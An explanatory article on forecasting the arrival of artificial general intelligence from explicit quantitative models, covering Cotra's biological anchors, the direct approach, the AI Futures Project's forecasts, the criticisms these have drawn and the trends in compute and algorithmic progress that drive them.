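# Forecasting artificial general intelligence from explicit models instead of expert opinion

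## What it means to forecast general AI from a model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. It has been a goal of AI research since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and forecasters still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Many published dates come from elicitation, which means asking researchers or practised forecasters for a year or a probability and combining their answers. Others come from a model. The modeller writes down what AGI would require, how much of that the world has now and how fast the supply is growing, then calculates when the supply will meet the requirement, so readers who disagree with the date can trace it to specific assumptions.

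The approach dates back to at least 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy used the same comparison in a much more detailed calculation. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, builds on this work.

### Which milestone?

Forecasters often mean different things by "AGI". In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson means software that can do practically every kind of mental work as well as any human, at no greater cost. One version of the question in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, set a lower bar. It asked about machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander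 requires only AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Machines could meet the survey's definition years before they met Davidson's.

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term "AGI" and forecasts narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder need not be able to draft a contract or diagnose a patient, so it should arrive before AGI, perhaps well before. It may be close. According to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. Neither figure establishes how close the milestone is, because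 the people who write the remaining code may also be deciding what the AI writes and checking it.

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A machine that could do most jobs would not qualify if nobody used it. Alexander forecasts capability and use separately. He gives even odds of AGI, on his definition, by 2034, and then only even odds that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within another ten years.

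Surveys by the research group AI Impacts have produced very different dates for two closely related achievements. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet in the latest round, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues had found gaps of more than sixty years in earlier rounds and could not explain them. Anyone who checks a model against an expert date therefore has to specify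 which question the experts were answering.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. In its question about tasks, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about its assumptions. Some of its forecasters had assumed no government slowdown, while its documentation implied otherwise. Its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are earlier than those of an unconditional forecast that allows for slowdowns by governments or companies.

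In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that substantial disagreement remains even when people share a definition and the same information. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and human researchers checked it.

### Computation as the yardstick

Many models for forecasting AGI measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Developers train an AI system by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it takes. These totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, $10^{26}$ FLOP is one order of magnitude more than $10^{25}$.

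Supply grows through better algorithms as well as better hardware and bigger budgets. As researchers improve the algorithms, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less computation each year. Modellers account for this with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. If a company uses $10^{26}$ FLOP on a training run, and its algorithms need a quarter of the computation that the reference year's algorithms needed, the run counts as $4 \times 10^{26}$ effective FLOP.

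To say that the new algorithms reach a fixed level of performance with a quarter of the computation, someone needs a way to measure whether an old system and a new one are equally capable. The AI Futures Project gave this as a reason for changing its model's default display from effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It also called the idea that training computation alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

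### The basic calculation

Let $S_0$ be the present supply of whatever the model counts, $g$ the factor by which the supply grows each year, and $R$ the requirement, meaning the amount the modeller thinks is enough for AGI. After $t$ years the supply is $S_0 g^t$. Set that equal to $R$ and solve for $t$:

$$t = \frac{\log(R/S_0)}{\log(g)}$$

The number of years remaining is the number of factors of ten between the present and the requirement, divided by the number gained each year. If the supply is effective compute, $g$ is the annual growth factor of physical computation multiplied by that of algorithmic efficiency. If physical computation triples each year and algorithmic efficiency doubles, then $g = 6$, and the supply grows by a factor of ten about every fifteen months.

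The AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation is a simple example. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If AGI corresponds to revenue of $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold. At the late-2025 growth rate, this takes $\log 5000 / \log 4.1 = 6.0$ years, until around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight, but grants that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

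That second problem affects the date less than one might expect. Lowering the requirement tenfold, to $10 trillion, makes the date only 1.6 years earlier, because the wait depends on the logarithm of $R$. The growth rate matters more. If revenue only doubled each year, the wait would go from six years to more than twelve. When growth is fast, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still get a tolerable date, but an error in the growth rate scales the entire wait.

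The formula also holds the growth rate $g$ fixed. In reality, investors may lose interest, or AI may speed up the research that drives $g$, and the modeller then needs more equations to update $g$ over time. These extended models usually still compare a growing supply with a requirement.

Since nobody knows $R$ or $g$ exactly, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with inputs picked at random from plausible ranges. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap to AGI is between two and eight orders of magnitude and that growth is between threefold and tenfold a year. The computer picks a gap and a growth rate, calculates the date AGI arrives, and repeats this thousands of times. The shortest possible time to AGI is two years and the longest is almost seventeen. The median is the middle date when all the results are put in order. AGI has arrived in a tenth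 of the runs by the 10th percentile date, and in nine tenths by the 90th.

The spread is often lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, after adjusting the model's output by judgement, put his 10th percentile for the automated coder in mid-2027, his median in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is only five years before it, so the median alone doesn't show how late he thinks the automated coder could arrive. One cause, according to the AI Futures Project, is that it expects computation and research staff to grow more slowly the further out it projects, which spreads the late arrivals over many years.

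### Trends, equations and judgements

Every model of this kind combines measured trends, equations that connect them, and parameters set by judgment. A three-number model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 is small enough to show all of these. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. In the model, uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of an automated coder in spring 2028, counting from August 2026.

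The equation here is an exponential curve, which the group chose as the best simple option. In the group's fuller model, the doublings speed up over time. The trend is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x within seven months. That works out to a doubling every two months, or about every three and a half months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who sense slower growth.

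The present uplift of 2x is even less certain. He chose it by weighing the employees' 4x against evidence that included a study by the evaluation group METR, which found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR itself thought the study was biased low, and he treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04x and keeping everything else the same would lengthen the 21 months to almost four years. The 20x is a judgement about a situation no company has been in, but it affects the forecast less than it might seem to, since using the fuller model's median of 32x instead would add under four months.

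No AGI model has laws of physics for its equations and only observations for its inputs, as an eclipse prediction does, so "from first principles" is a poor description of these forecasts, though people sometimes use it. The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Models differ in how much their answers depend on guesses. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs have real predictive value, such as trends in computation, which follow from hardware economics. The requirement $R$ is usually much less certain, because nobody has built an AGI and measured what it requires.

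Surveys also involve some modelling. Grace and colleagues took three year-and-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers and averaged the curves. So models and opinions differ in degree, depending on how many of the steps from the evidence to the forecast date someone has written down and how many of those steps anyone has measured.

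### Other ways to get a date

Survey researchers ask many AI specialists what they expect. Panel organisers ask experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, questions that are easier to check. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expects AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Prediction markets and forecasting sites pool participants' bets or estimates. Davidson took priors from four classes of precedent, including other technologies, ambitious goals of serious scientific fields and famous mathematical conjectures. After adjusting for the rapid growth in AI researchers and computation, he gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036.

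Davidson's method takes the outside view, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Taking the inside view means mapping the steps to AGI and estimating how long they will take. To show what the outside view leaves out, Davidson asks what odds of AGI someone should give after being isolated since AI research began. That person has received only annual figures for researchers and computation, plus the news that AGI has not arrived. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) contrasts this with Cotra's report, which takes an inside view by treating training computation as the main obstacle and estimating when it will be overcome.

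Inside and outside views are both models here, with equations and parameters, so the difference between them is not the difference between modelling and opinion. An inside view can get the steps to general AI wrong. Davidson's isolated forecaster, who takes the outside view, cannot make that mistake, but would not know that AI now writes most of the code at a leading AI company, which seems like important evidence to leave out in 2026. Davidson recommends starting from the outside view and adjusting for the details.

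### Why build a model at all?

The AI Futures Project argues for forecasting with explicit models. Its forecasters weigh many considerations anyway, and they find these hard to combine without a quantitative framework. A model also lets readers inspect each argument and change the numbers. The forecasters' best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

A second reason is that a model's inputs can be updated as new data arrives. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and listed the causes. Most concerned METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR had released a new version of the measurements, three new AI models had results, and both men had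 shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Another cause was Kokotajlo's impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. On a plain exponential with his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, and readers can disagree with it only because he wrote it down.

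Models also help locate disagreements. A co-author at the AI Futures Project could name particular parameters that led him and Kokotajlo to expect different dates. Of the considerations outside the model, the biggest was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

The main worry is that a model will produce a date to the month from inputs that are mostly guesses, which makes the guesses look more reliable than they are. For example, when the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of repairs to the model than because of new evidence about AI. Among other faults, the earlier model had neglected diminishing returns to software research. Its equations were public, which helped people find the mistake eventually but did not keep it out of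 the published model.

Modellers can also bias their results unintentionally. The group concedes that it may have subconsciously picked parameters that confirmed its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift numbers. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to scrutinise the influential models as harshly as people scrutinise climate and macroeconomic projections, and they point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

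## Estimating how much computation general intelligence needs

The first people to forecast AGI from computing trends set the requirement $R$ by estimating how fast the brain computes. They assumed that AGI would arrive around the time computers became equally fast.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the retina, because computer programs could already do some of its work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated how much computation those programs needed and scaled that figure up to the whole brain, which gave about $10^{13}$ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. About ten years later he raised the estimate to $10^{14}$ and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

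The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation from the number of connections between its neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered this to $10^{16}$, which he considered cautious. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up Kurzweil's argument about the growth of computing power. In 2011 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2023 he still gave even odds by 2028.

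By 2010 the fastest supercomputers ran at more than $10^{15}$ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's first estimate, but nobody had built an AGI. A fast enough machine still needs the right program. In machine learning, developers find that program by training, which takes far more computation than running the result. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the computation needed to train a mind with the algorithms of 2020, rather than to run one, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done.

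### The speed of a brain

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computation from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of her report, gives Carlsmith's range as $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. The brain has about $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each one passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal takes perhaps one FLOP, which gives about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, in the middle of that range.

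All three numbers are rough. Cotra quotes Carlsmith's ranges as $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and 0.1 to 2 signals per second. The figure of one FLOP per signal is even less certain, because it depends on how much of the biology a computer would have to copy. Some research suggests that computation also happens in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and Carlsmith's multiplication leaves that out.

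Cotra settled on $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for the brain, then multiplied by ten because she thought the AI designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. She based this partly on comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts, and of AI systems with animals. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she thought it was about as impressive as a honeybee. This comparison baffled Alexander.

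In 2026 a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, raised a better objection, which Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Several of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can hardly measure how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

### From running a model to training it

Three of Cotra's six anchors combine the brain's speed with what researchers know about training neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Her formula is

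$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For written text, that amount of data is three or four words. Cotra's central value for $F$ is the $10^{16}$ from the previous step.

$P$ is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Networks in 2020 typically used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and Cotra thought a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. From these ranges she chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. That makes $P$ about $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

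The model must learn from $K P^{\alpha}$ data points, and larger models need more. Cotra set $K$ at 1,700 and $\alpha$ at 0.8, based on theory and experiments.

$H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. A data point is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but it could take years if the model runs a company.

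Take a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about $3.2 \times 10^4$ seconds. The number of data points is

$$1700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

or about two per parameter. The training requirement is then

$$10^{16} \times 3.2 \times 10^{4} \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra's own median for horizons of this kind is $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, about seven times lower. She multiplied probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. She thought a well-run project could buy $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar in 2020. At that price, even this lower amount would cost $300 quadrillion, or several thousand years of the world's economic output.

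This formula amplifies errors in the brain estimate, because a faster model is also assumed to have more parameters and therefore to need more data. Raising $F$ tenfold raises the training requirement about sixtyfold. Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so the training requirement spans about seven.

### How long is one lesson?

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any length from one second to 32 years plausible and divided the range into short, medium and long anchors, each covering three orders of magnitude.

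Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly AI systems learned. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while a professional player needs a few years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She didn't expect researchers to write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to produce it. Evolution produced this ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years. If judging how well an animal learns takes about a generation, one data point in training might last that long too.

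She also gave several reasons why much shorter horizons might be enough. A model can imitate human experts, or people can reward moves that they know tend to lead to good results later. Long chains of reasoning consist of short steps, which a model could learn separately. Skills that a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition do. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty minutes.

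A real training run would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the data is used to teach the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder is used to teach slightly longer ones, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, a change that raises the training requirement by a factor of more than 100,000. Nobody had measured that share.

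### Lifetimes, genomes and evolution

The other three anchors take more from biology. The lifetime anchor treats childhood as a training run. A brain doing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary. She raised the estimate because babies may be born with knowledge that a computer would have to learn, such as what faces look like, and because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

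The genome anchor keeps the $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second but cuts the parameters to $7.5 \times 10^8$, the number of bytes in the human genome. It is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, not among the brains themselves, and that researchers might do something similar. Evaluating a genome takes a lifetime, so Cotra used horizons of 1 to 32 years. She doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, and took the anchor more seriously as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons.

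The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra put that period at about $10^{16}$ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was roughly a nematode, a worm doing about $10^4$ FLOP per second, and that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any moment. Multiplying the three numbers gives $10^{41}$ FLOP.

These are her medians and weights:

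| Anchor | Length of one data point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
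| Evolution | not used | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | | 10% |

Other summaries differ in places. For example, Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons in its 2022 guide to the report.

Each median hides a wide spread. The lifetime anchor's multiplier alone has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

Cotra set the weights by judgement, partly by starting with the largest estimate and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation would be enough. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar had learned a difficult game with less computation than evolution performed in a second. She then gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount would be enough, which she called a "naive default". She assumed no transformative AI this century in the remaining 10% of cases, where evolution's total would not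 be enough.

### The direct approach

*The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, proposes a way to estimate the computation needed without comparing it to the brain's. It starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that show how a language model's prediction errors shrink as its training computation grows. Some error always remains, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. The rest of the error measures the gap between the model's writing and human writing, which shrinks smoothly as computation grows.

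Suppose a judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Each token, a word or part of a word, gives the judge a little evidence, and the average amount per token is the gap, $\delta$. If the judge starts at even odds and wants to be 99% sure, the number of tokens needed is about

$$n = s \times \frac{\ln 99}{\delta}$$

where $s$ is 1 for a perfect judge and larger for a human one, who misses much of the evidence. As training computation grows, $\delta$ falls and the judge needs a longer text. If the text has to be longer than a whole scientific paper before the judge can tell, then in practice the model can write papers as people do. The forecaster picks a length that would make AI transformative and reads off the computation from the scaling law.

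For example, under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its language model Chinchilla, a model trained on $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP has a $\delta$ of about 0.24, so a perfect judge needs only about 19 tokens. Suppose a human judge needs 50 times as much text. For that judge to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a long paper, $\delta$ must fall to 0.023, which takes about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the length adds about six and a half orders of magnitude to the computation required.

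The method assumes that the scaling law holds for models millions of times larger than the ones used to fit it. It also assumes that a model whose writing can't be told apart from a scientist's can do a scientist's work, at least the part done in writing, and that there is enough text to train it. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the answer as an upper bound, because imitating people closely may be an inefficient way to acquire their abilities. A system could do excellent research even if its writing were easy to tell apart from a person's.

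The direct approach improves on Cotra's by using measurements instead of the brain, but it still depends on a guessed length. Cotra had to guess how long each data point would last, while Barnett and Besiroglu have to guess the length of text that must fool a judge. Changing their guess by a factor of ten changes the estimated computation by more than the full width of one of Cotra's horizon categories.

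### Does the brain have anything to do with it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected all brain-based forecasts in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter, and predicts that ships will travel through space once they are that big.

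Yudkowsky's second argument is that the computation required is not fixed, because it depends on what researchers know. *Bio Anchors*, a web page that collects passages from the debate, includes one of his challenges: play professional-level Go with the techniques of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, which comes to roughly that factor over about a decade. Yudkowsky argued that the methods of 2006 would have needed far more computation than that, if they could have done it at all. He expected AGI to come from new ideas, and thought that counting synapses could not predict when they would arrive.

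The best-known defence is Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. On his blog, Cold Takes, he called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative about transformative AI, with caveats. If the amounts of computation in Cotra's report would be enough to find a general intelligence by brute force, then AGI should arrive by the time someone can afford them, or sooner with better ideas. This bound doesn't depend on a causal link between the brain's computation and the arrival of AGI.

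This answers the Victorian comparison fairly well, since nobody had a reason to think that a moon-sized ship would fly, whereas larger neural networks had been getting more capable for years. But the bound depends on the claim that brute force would work, and even the evolution anchor, supposedly the safest, may be too low. Counting neurons leaves out the animals' environment, some of which a simulation of evolution would also have to compute. Cotra knew that her total might be too small, but she also thought engineers could improve on natural selection, so she left the figure unchanged as a "fudge" between the two. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and attempts another estimate based on thermodynamics.

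A bound also supports less than Cotra claimed. According to Astral Codex Ten, she first saw training one huge model as an upper bound, then found reasons it might be a lower bound, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate. Her median of 2052 came from that estimate. Karnofsky's defence would justify a much weaker statement, such as "probably before 2100".

So far, Yudkowsky has done better than Cotra on the date. He expected AGI well before the 2050s, and many forecasters now agree. It is less clear how much credit his reasons deserve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander writes that the paradigm shift he thought Yudkowsky was predicting has not happened, and that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come early either way, because people would look for a new approach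 if the existing one was slow. Alexander thinks that argument held up.

A writer on the forum LessWrong disputes the first part. Since 2024 AI companies have made large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, and the writer counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 took only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, whereas earlier generations took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another participant replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it matters less than the many orders of magnitude gained through training. On either view, a model's capability now depends on more than its training computation, which is a problem for any requirement stated in training FLOP alone.

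### How much does the requirement matter?

In his 2026 review, Alexander finds that the model's estimates barely change when he drops every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

This happens because Cotra put equal weight on either side of the medium-horizon anchor. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35%, as do the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that no anchor is high enough. The median therefore falls roughly in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, and removing both sides leaves it there. Removing them also eliminates most of the uncertainty, including the chance of a very early or very late arrival. The result shows that the strange anchors did little harm to Cotra's median, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the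 medium-horizon anchor is right. Alexander isn't sure whether the method worked as intended or succeeded by luck.

He also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters when the gap is about twelve orders of magnitude. This is slightly overstated. Three orders of magnitude take more than five years at the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, about 3.6-fold a year, and about three years at the 10.7-fold a year that Alexander reports for recent years.

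The LessWrong author isn't reassured by the cancelling. Averaging helps when several noisy methods estimate the same quantity, as when two studies measure the effect of mosquito nets, but it doesn't help when the process that produces the estimates is unsound. If an economist's growth forecast gave 10% to the Second Coming and 10% to gifts from aliens, a prime minister would wonder about the other 80%, even if the two cancelled out. The author thinks a calculation dominated by nematodes should raise similar doubts about the rest of the estimate. The author also says that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part of the job, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

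Forecasters can measure growth rates, but they can't measure how much computation AGI requires. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can yet show that Cotra's estimate of this requirement was wrong. Later data did show that her growth rates were wrong, especially the rate for algorithms. Alexander reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. That date is still in the future, so it doesn't show that her estimate of the requirement was right. But because wrong growth rates can also make a forecast too late, a late forecast alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

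### Catching a wrong requirement early

Developers can test low estimates of the requirement first. If they train a model with the estimated amount of computation and don't get AGI, the estimate was too low for the methods they used. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below the $10^{23}$ FLOP that AlphaStar had used and partly discounted everything up to $10^{27}$, reasoning that companies would already have bought something so valuable if it were that cheap. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

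Later training runs provide a further test. Suppose a developer used $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025 and algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020. That run would equal about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is above the lifetime anchor's median. Developers have carried out runs of about this size without producing AGI, so the lifetime anchor now looks less plausible than when Cotra gave it a 5% weight. The short-horizon median of $10^{31}$ FLOP is still nearly three orders of magnitude higher than such a run.

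It is harder to show that an estimated requirement is too high, since the clearest evidence would be AGI itself. Forecasters can check whether anyone has achieved something smaller with much less computation than the same method predicts. Cotra calculated that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. If someone had done it for a hundredth of that, it would have cast serious doubt on her formula. She ran the same test on the genome anchor, which implied a cost of under $3 million, and took the lack of any such model as substantial evidence against that anchor. The test requires a model trained for the task, though. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but OpenAI trained it mainly on text, so its skill at new games is weak evidence about the formula.

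Model size offers another check. If a model uses $10^{11}$ parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter, and handles five tokens per subjective second, it runs at $10^{12}$ FLOP per subjective second, about what Cotra attributed to a mouse. AI companies rarely publish these figures, but if models of roughly that size now write most of the code at a leading company, her figure of $10^{16}$ looks too high for that sort of work. However, these models may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which would make their computation per task higher than the comparison suggests.

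Researchers can also test the formula's inputs one at a time, for example against DeepMind's 2022 scaling law. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the researcher Jacob Hilton wrote that data now appeared to grow in direct proportion to parameters, whereas Cotra had used parameters to the power 0.8. If the two rules agree for a model the size of GPT-3, the new one requires four or five times as much data at $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about horizons.

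The direct approach is more sensitive. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same scaling law to DeepMind's data and got different constants. With their constants, the requirement in the illustration above falls by almost two orders of magnitude, from $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ to about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, because of a statistical correction alone.

The evidence on horizon length is the hardest to interpret. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses METR's time horizons to test which horizon length AGI requires. He rules out the anchor with horizons of seconds because AI systems had mastered most tasks that take people seconds, and were working through those that take hours, yet AGI had not arrived. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, since most projects don't take that long or can be split up.

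METR measures how long a task a finished system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience each data point takes during training, so a system trained with a short horizon may still be able to do long tasks. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next token, which has about the shortest horizon possible. If those models can then do work that takes people hours, short-horizon training has carried over to long tasks, as Cotra thought it might, and the short-horizon anchor gains support. But developers also train models directly on longer tasks by rewarding success at the end. If most of the recent improvement came from that training, the medium-horizon anchor would gain support instead. Outsiders can't easily tell, because companies seldom disclose how they divide computation between the two kinds of training.

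## Projecting growth in computing power and algorithms

Once a forecaster has a training requirement, the date depends on how fast developers are approaching it. Cotra estimated that rate from three inputs: how much someone will spend on a single training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how quickly algorithmic progress lowers the requirement. Cotra and Davidson both left out a fourth input, the length of the run, which matters because the same chips do twice as much computation in six months as in three.

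In his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared their assumptions with figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI. Those figures combine data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of what AI companies plan to do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, has newer numbers for spending, chips and physical computation. The table shows yearly multiples. Where the last column has a range, the lower figure comes from Alexander's review and the higher one uses the dashboard.

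| Input | Cotra (2020) | Davidson (2023) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | – | 3.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | – | 1.5 |
| Physical computation | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 15 |

Run length has no row because a longer run uses more chip time and so already shows up in Epoch's spending figure.

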